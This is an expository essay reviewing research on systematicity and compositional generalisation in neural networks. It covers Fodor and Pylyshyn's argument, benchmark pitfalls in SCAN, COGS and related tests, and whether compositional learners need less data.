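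Neural networks do some of the most demanding reasoning there is, but this does not show that systematicity is unnecessary, because the evidence that such networks are unsystematic comes from a very different network from those that do the reasoning. The network that failed is tiny and knows only a handful of invented words, while the models that produced the proofs, which Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test, are enormously larger and have trained on a large share of what people have written. To show that systematicity is unnecessary, a critic would need a single model that can prove hard theorems and also stumbles over simple recombinations of words it knows well. The closest evidence is the sensitivity to capitalisation and tone that Griffiths and colleagues described, but that is a failure to ignore irrelevant details, in older models.

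A defender might reply that any system able to write a computer-checked proof of a new theorem satisfies the precondition, and so is not a counterexample to it, because it must be able to recombine familiar pieces. Such a proof consists of many small steps, and each must apply a definition or an earlier result to the right objects in the right order. The checker rejects a step that needs "a is less than b" if the model has only shown that b is less than a.

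This seems to me the more natural reading of the proofs, but it has limits too. Thousands of agents can try many combinations while the checker rejects the bad ones, so a correct proof is weak evidence of how reliably any one model combines ideas on its first attempt. Symbols in formal mathematics have nearly fixed meanings, so success there may not carry over to words like "good" or "chicken", whose meanings depend more on context. The proofs also would not satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, who could have accepted that a network might behave systematically but wanted to know why minds are systematic.

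A defender of the requirement can still make a narrower claim than "no systematicity, no understanding", namely that knowing a word includes being able to use it in new sentences, within the limits that speakers of the language observe. A network that handles "all" correctly with familiar animals but inconsistently with blickets has at best a partial grasp of "all". Idioms and human mistakes do not refute this claim, because neither gives an example of a person who understands a language but cannot recombine most of its words. The claim does not imply that a network that fails one recombination test understands nothing, or that one that passes them all understands everything.

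The critic can fairly conclude that understanding a language does not require perfect systematicity, since people lack it and it is no advantage in using English, and that the 1988 argument was not about understanding in machines. But the critic has not shown that a mind could do without systematicity altogether. Showing this would require an example of a speaker, human or artificial, who uses a language well across many topics and understands "John loves the girl" but cannot understand "the girl loves John".

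## What a pass or a fail on these tests shows

Whether a given model is systematic is mostly a question for experiments, which so far have mostly produced test scores. Scores describe a model's outputs, but Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about the mental states that produce behaviour. Vegner and colleagues therefore distinguish behavioural systematicity, in a model's outputs, from representational systematicity, in the internal states and operations that produce those outputs. They argue that researchers often test for behavioural systematicity and then draw conclusions about representational systematicity.

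### From behaviour to the states behind it

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty. They cannot observe memory directly, so they measure something else, such as how many words from a list a person recalls. Sometimes they measure the wrong thing. In one task, an animal sees two shapes of the same colour and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal understood "same" and "different", until Mike Young and colleagues showed that some animals were only responding to how varied the items were. Failure can also mislead. A small child who doesn't look for a hidden toy may not know that it still exists, or may have lost interest in it.

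In the first of three cases that Vegner and colleagues distinguish, a model behaves systematically on a test that does not require systematicity. We can't infer anything about its internal states from this, because memorisation or a shortcut could have produced the same score. They add that a failure on a badly designed test is equally uninformative. This is true if the test also requires an unrelated skill that a systematic model might lack, but if the test's only fault is that it is too easy, a failure still counts against the model.

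If a model passes a test that only a systematic learner should be able to pass, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations. Anyone who accepts their argument can treat the pass as evidence of this, but proof would require examining the model's internal states. If nothing systematic were found there, the model would be the counterexample that Fodor and Pylyshyn's opponents have been looking for since 1988.

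In the third case, a model fails a test that does require systematicity. The model may have no systematic representations, or it may have them but not use them at a later stage of processing. Vegner and colleagues describe an example of the second possibility, a 2024 experiment in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a Transformer on a task that depended on several hidden variables. The researchers could read the variables off the network's internal states, yet the network failed on new combinations of them.

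All this assumes that somebody has checked what the test requires. For several of the best-known results, later checks changed the picture.

### Passes that mislead

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) suspected that SCAN was easier than it looked. A recurrent network normally receives its previous action as an input when it chooses the next one. They removed this input, so the network had no direct information about its previous output. They also built a reversed dataset, NACS, in which the network reads the actions and has to write a command that would produce them.

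| Split | SCAN, full network (%) | SCAN, connection cut (%) | NACS, full network (%) | NACS, connection cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 51.2 |
| "Turn left" withheld | 59.1 | 90.8 | 55.9 | 16.9 |
| "Jump" withheld | 12.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The cut made no difference on SCAN's random split and helped on the "turn left" split. A network can solve most of SCAN by moving along the command, translating one piece at a time and counting the repetitions, so it hardly needs to keep track of what it has already written. It does need to in NACS, because WALK JUMP can be translated as "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", and a network that has written "walk" has to continue with "and".

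The shortcut does not solve all of SCAN, since the networks still failed on "jump". But after Bastings and colleagues added just eight composed "jump" commands to the training data, the network with the cut connection scored 99.0% on SCAN and 3.2% on NACS. Translating a command piece by piece is a simple kind of composition, but SCAN requires so little of it that a high score is almost no evidence of ability on harder tasks. The cut did only modest damage in real translation, however, lowering the network's English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 32.1 to 30.2.

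Pretraining makes a pass misleading in a different way. A model pretrained on web text has almost certainly seen words such as "hedgehog" in the grammatical positions that COGS withholds from its training set. Psychologists avoid this problem with invented words. A child who says "wugs" after hearing of one "wug" must be applying a rule, because the child cannot be remembering the plural, as they might with "slugs".

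Najoung Kim and colleagues (2022) gave T5 a test of this sort. They replaced the restricted words in COGS with strings such as "bahufowu", which do not occur in T5's pretraining text, and the score fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%. The loss seems to have come mainly from the strings themselves rather than from recombination, since T5 got 70–78% of sentences right when the strings appeared in the same grammatical positions as in training, and 74–80% when they appeared in new ones.

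When the researchers instead gave each restricted word a new entry in T5's vocabulary, with a vector that pretraining had never adjusted, the score dropped to between 6% and 32%. In the best of these versions, T5 handled 79% of sentences with the new entries in familiar positions and only 37% with them in new positions. A small T5 without pretraining scored 75%, compared with 28% for its fully pretrained counterpart. The experiment with invented strings is a better guide to how T5 copes with unfamiliar words in ordinary use. The experiment with new vocabulary entries matters more for the theoretical question, because a model with a general rule for nouns should apply it to any noun, however the word enters the system.

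In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) made similar replacements in SCAN's "turn left" split and in GeoQuery, a collection of human-written geography questions. Scores fell sharply for the pretrained models but not for networks trained from scratch. Outsiders rarely know all of a large model's training data, so Vegner and colleagues suggest limiting claims of strong systematicity to models that researchers have trained themselves.

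Models that match pictures with captions raise the same doubt. Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied CLIP, a widely used model of this type, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*. New methods keep improving CLIP's scores on tests of whether it attaches properties to the right objects. But on artificial data, where the researchers controlled which pairings occurred in training, accuracy fell steadily as more of the tested pairings were new.

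### Fails that mislead

*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) traced much of networks' failure on the structural cases of COGS to the way COGS writes its answers, so the zero scores on those cases are weaker evidence than they seemed that networks cannot interpret simple sentences. The numbers on the variables are just labels, so replacing x₁ with x₇ throughout the formula for "A cat smiled" leaves the meaning unchanged, but exact-match scoring marks the new formula wrong.

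Some obstacles to passing these tests were trivial details of notation. COGS writes a variable as three symbols ("x", an underscore and a number) but writes names such as "Emma" directly. In the training data, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most frequent name, does so 4,279 times, so networks are biased towards writing "x" after a comma. One test takes names that appear only in isolation during training and puts them in object position, where they follow a comma. When Wu and colleagues deleted the "x" and the underscore everywhere, a Transformer's score on this test rose from 62.4% to 81.1%.

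Kim and Linzen pointed out that sentences with deeper nesting also tend to be longer. Because COGS numbers variables by word position, longer sentences need higher numbers, some of which never occur in training. If the highest number in training is 47, the vector for 48 still has its random starting value when the test begins. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered them, so that training included the higher numbers but no deeper nesting. Both of their networks then scored far above the best published results of 25% for nested clauses and 35% for nested phrases like "in the bottle in the box".

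Modified subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned", were the hardest case. In training, only objects have modifiers, and objects come late in the sentence, so modified nouns always have fairly high numbers, whereas the test requires low ones. Wu and colleagues tried several additions to the training data that would break this association.

| Addition to the training data | Recurrent network (%) | Transformer (%) |
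|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Some modified objects moved to the front ("The box in the tent Emma lended") | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| The same, with "um" inserted at random | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| Phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", with their own symbol in the logical form | 54.9 | 24.7 |
| The same phrases, with the symbol already used for "on the table" | 88.7 | 82.7 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the numbering convention caused most of the failure. The first two additions partly support this, since they raised both networks' scores above zero without including any modified subjects. The last two are weaker evidence. "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" has a modified subject, so these additions supply much of the structure that the test was supposed to withhold. With the shared symbol, the network only has to treat "on the table" like a phrase it has already seen attached to subjects.

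Wu and colleagues then built a revised dataset, ReCOGS. It numbers variables randomly and accepts any answer that matches the correct one after consistent renaming of variables, whatever the order of its parts. On modified subjects, the recurrent network averaged 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. Both scored higher when the researchers restored the numbering by position, so that convention had helped on some sentences and hurt on others. Networks trained from scratch therefore still had trouble with ReCOGS, although the zeros on COGS had overstated how much trouble they had.

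The answer format can also flatter a model. Linlu Qiu and colleagues had rewritten COGS without variables, and Drozdov and colleagues tested their prompting method on this version. In it, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes

need(agent = zebra, xcomp = walk(agent = zebra)).

The rewritten version means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, and it does not require the two to be the same animal. It therefore leaves out one of the harder parts of interpreting a sentence, tracking which words refer to the same individual. Wu and colleagues call the high scores on this version partly illusory.

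SCAN's "jump" result may also be partly a product of its design. In 2022, Arkil Patel and colleagues found that simple changes to the training data, such as including more basic commands, let ordinary networks reach nearly perfect scores on a withheld command. Four verbs may be too few for a network to learn that verbs form a class.

Some tests also have no single right answer, given the training data. Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a test is fair only if the training set contains enough to support the generalisation the test requires. A learner who has seen modifiers on objects but never on subjects could reasonably conclude that only objects take them, because real languages treat subjects and objects differently in many ways. Wu and colleagues accept that the COGS test of this generalisation is arguably unfair, but still think it worth using. In *Distinguishing fair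 from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts compare an easy COGS task with one that every current model fails, and argue that the difference in difficulty comes from the tasks themselves.

According to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), all three structural tests in COGS are unfair in this sense. For instance, training sentences with at most two levels of nesting fit a language that allows only two. The paper still defends the tests, because its subject is human-like generalisation and people would expect a phrase to work in a new role. This seems right, but it changes what a failure means. A network that fails an unfair test lacks an expectation about language that people bring with them, but it has not necessarily missed anything in its data. A pretrained model might have picked up that expectation from other text.

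### Whether the tests agree

If all these datasets measured one ability, they should at least rank models in a similar order. Sun and colleagues checked this on 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, a set of human-written database questions. They tested six models: two recurrent networks and a Transformer, all trained from scratch; the pretrained models T5 and BART; and Neural-BTG, a model designed for compositional tasks.

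To compare two splits, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether both splits put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Sun and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare how 18 splits ranked the same models. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones average 0. Across the 153 pairs of splits, the average τ was 0.22. If we ignore ties, this means that two splits agreed on which of two models was better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random variation between training runs explains only part of the disagreement, since rankings from the same split in different runs had an average τ of 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs reached 0.7, the threshold Sun and colleagues set for high agreement.

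Five of those ten each pair a compositional split with a random one. For example, the random split of GeoQuery ranked the models in almost the same order as Spider's split by query pattern did (0.84). Random splits aren't meant to measure compositional ability, so this agreement probably reflects the models' general skill at translating questions into queries.

BART and T5 are an example of the disagreement. Their COGS scores of 78.6% and 82.9% suggest similar abilities, but they scored 0.4% and 95.0% on SCAN's withheld "jump" split. Four other models also scored below 1% on that split, so their order there is mostly noise. Such noise could lower the agreement between splits, but Sun and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.026) between how hard two splits were and how closely their model rankings agreed. However, they ranked only six models, which is a small number.

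Splits of the two human-written datasets agreed best with one another, at 0.54. Agreement averaged 0.22 between splits of the artificial datasets, and 0.19 between an artificial split and a human-written one. Dividing the data by the same method did not ensure agreement. Splits by length, which exist for all four datasets because Sun and colleagues added one to COGS, averaged only 0.16, and the length splits of SCAN and GeoQuery were slightly negatively related. If a method improves compositional generalisation on one dataset, that is therefore little reason to expect the same improvement on another.

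### Artificial languages and real ones

The low agreement between artificial and human-written data raises the question of what compositional behaviour would look like in a real language. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes studied this in English-to-Dutch translation in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* (2021). They trained Transformers on 1 million sentence pairs, on an eighth of a collection of 69 million pairs, and on the whole collection.

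In SCAN, as in arithmetic, a phrase means the same thing whatever surrounds it, but English doesn't always work this way. The Dutch translation of "dates" in "She hated bananas and she liked dates" depends on the word "bananas", which suggests that "dates" means the fruit. A translator has to translate most phrases locally but use the wider context for some.

A sentence can have several good translations, so Dankers and colleagues measured whether the models were consistent rather than correct. They joined two sentences with "and", changed the first, and checked whether the translation of the second stayed the same. They also changed one noun and checked whether only one word of the translation changed, though the Dutch word for "the" was allowed to change too. Finally, they swapped British words for American ones, such as "doughnut" for "donut".

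Consistency was generally low. Even changing the first sentence often altered the translation of the second. In the synonym test, only 24% of the inconsistencies involved the synonym itself, and the rest were elsewhere in the sentence. One model occasionally translated "doughnut" in "the king that eats the doughnut" as "ezel", which means donkey. Models trained on more data were more consistent, and so more compositional by this measure. This fits poorly with the idea that composition helps a learner learn from few examples.

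Dankers and colleagues then examined 900 inconsistent pairs by hand. In the tests that changed a noun or a neighbouring sentence, 40% of the inconsistencies contained a mistake in one translation, 38% were harmless rephrasings, 16% reflected an ambiguity in the English and 6% were differences in formatting. A score based on exact matches would count all of these equally. Rephrasing can still be a fault, though. The researchers found no sign that switching between British and American spelling had prompted a suitable change of style, so the models were varying their wording for no good reason.

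The models used irrelevant context when translating ordinary sentences, but with idioms they made the opposite error and ignored relevant context. Dankers and colleagues tracked how models learned to translate 20 English idioms whose correct Dutch translations are not literal. Early in training, the models produced almost nothing but common Dutch words. Later they translated the idioms word for word, and finally they learned the idiomatic versions. For example, "by heart" should become "uit het hoofd" ("from the head"), so "hart" in the translation is a sign that the model has translated the idiom word for word. A test in an artificial language without idioms or ambiguity can reveal that a model uses irrelevant context, but not that it ignores relevant context.

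### Interpreting a combination and finding one

Most of these tests give a model a combination and ask for its meaning. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces TranSGrid, a puzzle in which the model has to find the combination itself. The model sees two 6-by-6 boards of digits and must produce a sequence of actions that turns the first into the second. The ten kinds of action include shifting a row, swapping neighbouring columns and rotating a 2-by-2 block. Any sequence that works counts as correct.

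The puzzle is hard because actions interfere with one another. Qi and colleagues wrote twelve routines of three to five actions whose effects largely cancel, so only a few cells change and comparing the boards before and after reveals little about the actions taken. They built 4,800 puzzles balanced by the number of these routines (none to three) and by length (one to twelve actions). They trained seven Transformers, ranging from 1 million to 88 million weights, from scratch on 30 million random puzzles of up to nine actions.

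The largest model solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out puzzles, 55.3% of the new set, and 15.8% of the hardest third of the new set, where puzzles need nine to twelve actions. Most puzzles in that third are longer than any in training, so that score reflects both length and interference. But the models also did much worse on new puzzles than on ordinary ones at lengths they had trained on.

Qi and colleagues then added back two simplifications they think are common in earlier tests. One made the actions affect separate parts of the board, so their effects hardly interacted, as in SCAN, where "walk" means the same thing next to any other command. The other gave the model every action except the last, much as a SCAN command states what to do.

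| Puzzles | Largest model, single answer (%) | Largest model, best of eight answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| TranSGrid | 55.3 | 61.6 |
| TranSGrid, separate actions | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| TranSGrid, all but the last action given | 65.3 | 78.4 |

Separating the actions closed the gap. Giving the model the actions nearly closed it when any of eight answers could count, but left the model 14 points behind when it had only one answer. Qi and colleagues say that either simplification brings performance back to roughly the ordinary level, which slightly overstates the effect of the second. It is also unsurprising that a model does better when it has to supply only one action.

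The TranSGrid experiment gives a good reason not to treat a high score on SCAN or COGS as evidence of a general ability to recombine parts, because in those tests the input already contains the combination and the parts seldom change each other's effects. But TranSGrid is a puzzle for small networks, and finding a route between two boards is different from understanding a sentence. Someone could understand every command in SCAN and still be bad at this kind of search.

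### Scoring without a held-out test set

Much of the difficulty in testing pretrained models comes from dividing the data into training and test sets, because nobody can guarantee that the models haven't already seen the test combinations. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) propose a test without this division. They give a language model the whole dataset and ask it to write a program that reproduces the data. The score depends on how far the program uses the dataset's structure to describe it more concisely.

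The idea comes from a definition by Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), which measures the compositionality of a dataset as

K(outputs) / K(outputs | inputs).

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the outputs, either with or without access to the inputs. The ratio is high when the inputs make the outputs much easier to describe. No program can calculate K in general, so Xu and colleagues estimate it from the program the model writes.

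Their test dataset maps strings of four letters to 4-by-4 grids of dots and asterisks. Each position in the string has two possible letters, which makes 16 strings, and each letter determines four cells of the grid. The researchers convert the model's program into a table of correspondences and count the entries' contents. A table that uses the structure needs eight entries, each linking one letter to four cells, so its size is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A table that simply lists all 16 cases links four letters to sixteen cells each time, and its size is 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Every case that the program gets wrong adds another 20. If L is the total, the score is

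100 × (320 − L) / 280,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100.

The models did badly in two ways, and the score distinguishes between them. When each letter controlled a row, GPT-4o wrote short programs that were wrong on nearly all 16 cases, and it scored 0. When each letter controlled a column, Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors, but its programs mostly listed the cases one by one, and it scored 30.4.

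Scores depended heavily on layout, though the underlying rule was always the same. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled a row, 57.1 for a square block, 27.3 for a column and 0.7 for four scattered cells. The model receives the grids as text, one row after another, so cells in a row are next to each other in the text and cells in a column are not. All the models in the main experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

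The program scores did not track ordinary accuracy. When Xu and colleagues showed models eight of the cases and asked for the others, Alibaba's Qwen-Max got every row puzzle right but scored 46.7 for the programs it wrote. With blocks, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.7% of the answers right and scored 1.9 for its programs. The four models that the researchers checked wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time when told the rule in words, so weak programming skills do not explain the low scores.

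Xu and colleagues convert programs to tables with hand-made rules that may not suit other tasks or new styles of code, which has so far limited them to very simple data. A program that lists all 16 cases is also correct, so a score of zero may partly reflect how the program was written. The program is still only an output, and the model may not follow the same rule when it fills in a grid. The method therefore reduces the problem of prior exposure but does not reveal the internal states that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about.

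## Does composing well reduce the data a model needs?

In the puzzle that Xu and colleagues gave to language models, a table of 8 entries can describe all 16 cases. Savings like this are the reason to expect a learner that composes well to need less data. The saving is small here but grows very quickly with the size of the puzzle.

### The counting argument

Suppose a restaurant serves three courses and offers ten dishes for each. That makes 30 dishes and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible meals. Someone who learns the price of each meal as a separate fact has to see 1,000 bills, but someone who knows that a bill is the sum of three prices needs far fewer. If bills list the prices separately, ten are enough, because ten meals can include every dish once. If bills give only the total, 28 are enough. One is for a reference meal, and the other 27 are for meals that each swap a single dish. The price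 of any other meal is the reference meal's price plus the difference for each dish swapped.

With n choices for each of k slots, there are n × k parts and nᵏ combinations. The number of parts grows linearly with k, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

| Slots, with ten choices each | Parts | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 60 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000,000,000 |

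Languages have slots too, and SCAN's 20,910 commands use only 13 words. The same counting applies outside language. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) treats a picture as a selection from a set of possible objects.

The saving depends on two conditions. The first is that the parts combine without interacting. If the restaurant discounts certain pairings of main course and dessert, a learner has to see a bill for each of the 100 pairings and one for each of the nine remaining starters, 109 in all. If the owner prices every meal individually, the learner has to see all 1,000 bills. English has both kinds of exception, since the meaning of "good" depends on the noun after it and an idiom has a meaning of its own.

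The other condition is that the learner finds the right parts. A list of meals and totals is consistent with each dish having a price, but also with every meal being a special case, and neural networks have no built-in reason to prefer the first explanation. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues write in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* that researchers do not understand well when and why breaking a problem into parts makes learning more efficient than tackling it whole.

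### The comparison with children

Children are the usual evidence that language can be learned from far less data. Linzen's *Successes and Failures of Compositionally in Neural Networks for Language* charts the number of words that children hear against the number used to train four language models from 2018 to 2020. The children are from well-off American families and from the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia. The chart's scale runs to 100 billion words, and the children's bars are barely visible until Linzen switches to a logarithmic scale. Today's models train on far more text, so the gap has widened.

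The comparison shows that some learner can master a language from the number of words a child hears, but not that composition makes this possible. Children see and handle the things that words refer to, and other people answer them. They may also be born with expectations about language that have little to do with recombining parts. Children and models also learn different things. A large share of a model's training text is about subjects like chemistry, tax law and Python, and no child learns all of these from the words they hear by the age of ten.

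Linzen's case for building in a preference for composition is mostly practical. Someone who wants a model to translate questions into database queries often has only a small set of examples, and a model with the right preference would generalise correctly from them. But Linzen also asks whether a model trained on billions of English sentences needs to generalise to new sentence structures, since its training data contains nearly all the structures there are. This suggests that composition would help most where data is scarce, which is not the case for a large language model trained on English.

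Training two models on the same small body of text, only one of them designed to compose, would be a better test than the comparison with children. At least one Transformer designed to compose showed no gain in sample efficiency.

### What the training data must contain

Researchers can also control what a network sees in training and check which new combinations it then gets right. *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (Bogin, Gupta and Berant, 2022) studied four pretrained models this way, two versions each of T5 and BART. The models learned to translate questions into formal queries and were tested on queries that had not occurred in training. On 75–87% of the test questions, either all four models were right or all four were wrong. If each had made its mistakes at random, they would have agreed on only 16–57%. A question's difficulty therefore depends mostly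 on the question and the training data, and much less on the model.

Bogin and colleagues traced the difficulty to local structures. A formal query is a tree of symbols, and a local structure is a small connected piece of the tree, such as a function and one of its arguments. They predicted that a question would be hard if its query contained a local structure that never occurred in training, unless a similar one did. Two structures are similar if they differ in one symbol and the two symbols tend to occur in the same surroundings. In one example, the correct query has `exists` directly under `or`, a pair missing from the training data. All four models wrote the query correctly up to that point, and then each continued it incorrectly in a different way.

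They scored the rule on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means separating hard questions from easy ones perfectly. It scored between 78 and 93 on five datasets, using the best size of structure for each. Predicting difficulty from query length did no better than guessing. They also removed whole families of similar structures from the training set of COVR, a dataset of artificial questions about images. Accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 94.6% on a more ordinary compositional split. When they left half of each family in the training set, accuracy was 92.6%.

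The counting argument still holds, with different numbers, if a network has to see every pair of neighbouring parts together but not every whole. With ten choices per slot, 100 examples can include every neighbouring pair, however many slots there are. Each example gives all the odd slots one choice and all the even slots another, and the 100 examples cover all the pairings. That is ten times what a learner of single parts would need, but still a tiny fraction of the ten billion combinations that ten slots allow. Bogin and colleagues also used this idea to choose training data. Given a limit on the number of examples, they picked ones that added new local structures, which matched or beat a random choice at almost every limit on three datasets.

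Variety matters as well as presence. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command joins two phrases. In training, one verb never occurs in one of the two positions, and in the test it always does. They then varied how evenly the eight verbs occurred in the other position, which they measured by entropy:

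H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the share of commands with verb v in that position. H is 0 if the same verb always occurs there, and 3 if all eight are equally common.

Accuracy rose with H for a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a Transformer. At H = 2, the Transformer was close to perfect when all eight verbs occurred at uneven frequencies, but scored only about 80% when four verbs occurred equally often and the other four never did. Cutting the number of distinct training examples from 6,000 to 3,000 hardly affected the Transformer.

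Wold and colleagues also tested a network by Gordon and colleagues that is designed to treat verbs as interchangeable, and it succeeded at every value of H, including 0. This directly supports the claim that composing well reduces the data a model needs, because a network with the right structure learned from examples that were too uniform for the others. But its designers had told it which words were verbs, so it had less to learn.

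*Diversity Drives, Coverage Follows* (Henry, 2026), a self-published study of a small T5 on COGS, found that the number of distinct training examples mattered most. Choosing examples to cover more pairs at first seemed to add 26 percentage points, but the gain came from a difference in the number of distinct examples, and coverage had no detectable effect of its own. Henry's result may be compatible with Wold and colleagues' finding that the number of examples is unimportant, because they worked with a very small language, where 3,000 examples may already be plenty, and COGS has a much larger vocabulary. The kind of text matters too. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found that including more computer code in the pretraining text improved compositional generalisation on tasks with formal outputs, such as semantic parsing.

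### The cost of hidden steps

The saving shrinks when a network has to discover an intermediate result that it never sees. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, measured by how much. In their simplest task, the answer to three input symbols is

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

The first function turns two symbols into a hidden one, and the second combines the hidden symbol with x₃. Both are tables filled in at random, so the network can't use regularities such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2. It trains only on the three inputs and the final answer.

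Suppose that the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) lead to the same hidden symbol, and that the training data contains both "a b e" and "c d e" with the same answer. A network could then treat the two pairs as interchangeable, and get "c d g" right after training on "a b g". Chang and colleagues call the set of inputs that such substitutions can reach from the training examples the *coverage* of the data. Their Transformer stayed at chance on inputs outside the coverage, which is one in fifty with 50 symbols. Its accuracy on covered inputs depended on how many shared contexts supported a substitution.

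They proved that a learner of this kind needs a number of examples that grows as nᶜ, where n is the number of symbols and

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

Here k is the number of shared contexts the learner needs before it accepts a substitution. The exponent is 2 when k is 1 and approaches 2.5 as k increases. The measured exponent for Transformers was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by about 4.8. The number of possible inputs grows eightfold, so the reduction in the share of inputs needed is modest. With 50 symbols, the network became reliable at about 20,000 examples, roughly a third of the 61,000 that the researchers could build from the table entries set aside for training. A network 20 times as large had the same exponent, but using three steps instead of two raised it to 2.58.

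The task itself accounts for part of the data requirement. Each table has n² entries, and no learner can infer a random entry without some information about it. Real languages are more regular, so learning them should take less data.

Training the network to write out the intermediate results removed much of the need for extra data, and the exponent for three steps fell from 2.58 to 1.76. It can be below 2 because the test uses only table entries that occurred in training. But writing out the steps did not fully solve a task in which x₂ affects the answer twice, once through f₁ and once directly. Without the written steps, the network failed on that task after seeing about 50,000 of the 61,000 possible inputs, and reached 96% only after 36,000 passes through the data. The parts interact in this task, as in the restaurant with the discounts, so most of the saving in data disappears.

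In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) withheld sequences of operations from training instead of inputs. They gave a small Transformer a string and a list of functions to apply to it in order. In one version, the functions were six random lookup tables, and the researchers trained on 80% of the possible sequences and tested on the rest. There are only 36 sequences of two functions, so the network saw about 29 of them. Networks trained only on final answers got none of the withheld sequences right, whether they had two functions or six. Networks trained on the intermediate strings as well were almost perfect.

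With more natural functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, the networks trained on final answers appeared to do much better. Pruthi and colleagues found that this was because different sequences of functions often do the same thing. For example, sorting a word and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking the most frequent letter straight away. Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training set and 4% when none did. The higher accuracy therefore came mostly from having learned equivalent sequences in training, rather than from learning to compose from a sample of the combinations.

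Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the training data became less like the test data, whether or not the networks wrote out intermediate steps. They varied how much the frequency of each function at each position differed between the two sets, for example by making a function common in first place in the test and rare there in training. Their networks were small and the functions only came in a simple sequence, so the result may not carry over to nested structures.

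*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports something similar for pretrained models that learn to write short programs. A handful of composed examples that allowed no shortcut taught the models to compose, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not. The resulting ability was modest. In one experiment, a model with eight billion weights solved 20.4% of new two-step programs, counting a program as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. It solved 25.1% when the outer function was familiar from one-step programs and 13.2% when it was not.

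### Languages that networks invent

All of this evidence concerns networks that learn a compositional task. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020, *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*) asked whether the language itself has to be compositional for its users to generalise. They had two networks, a sender and a receiver, play a game. The sender receives an object, such as a red circle, and produces a string of symbols. The receiver has to reconstruct the object from the string alone. The networks start with no shared code and develop one through training. The researchers withheld 10% of the attribute combinations from training, so the networks might meet blue triangles and red circles in training but blue circles only in the test.

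When there were enough possible objects, the networks communicated about new combinations almost perfectly. As in the SCAN results, this depended on variety, since it held even when the researchers kept the number of training examples fixed. The languages that generalised this well were often not compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues used three measures of compositionality, one of which asks whether each position in a message carries information about a single attribute. At least one of the three correlated significantly with accuracy on new combinations in only 4 of 141 settings. In one setting, languages with over 98% accuracy scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72 on the position measure, which has a maximum of 1.

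A compositional code is not necessary for generalising well, but it seems close to sufficient. Of the languages that scored above 0.5 on the measure of position, 90% generalised with over 80% accuracy.

Their other experiment is more relevant to how much data a model needs. They froze the sender and trained a new receiver to understand its language. New receivers learned the more compositional languages faster, with a correlation of up to 0.87 between compositionality and speed. However, the researchers measured speed in passes through the same data, which is not quite the same as needing fewer examples. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, by Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), reaches the opposite conclusion about speed from simulations with hand-made languages. Whether networks learn compositional languages more easily therefore seems to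 depend on the language and the learner.

### Letting a program do the composing

The newest version of the argument about data no longer relies on the network composing by itself. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) start from the cost of training models for long tasks. A model that does not combine what it has learned needs new training data for every new domain, even if it can already solve all the subproblems. Zhang told Scientific American that a model that can do tasks A and B separately does worse when given both at once.

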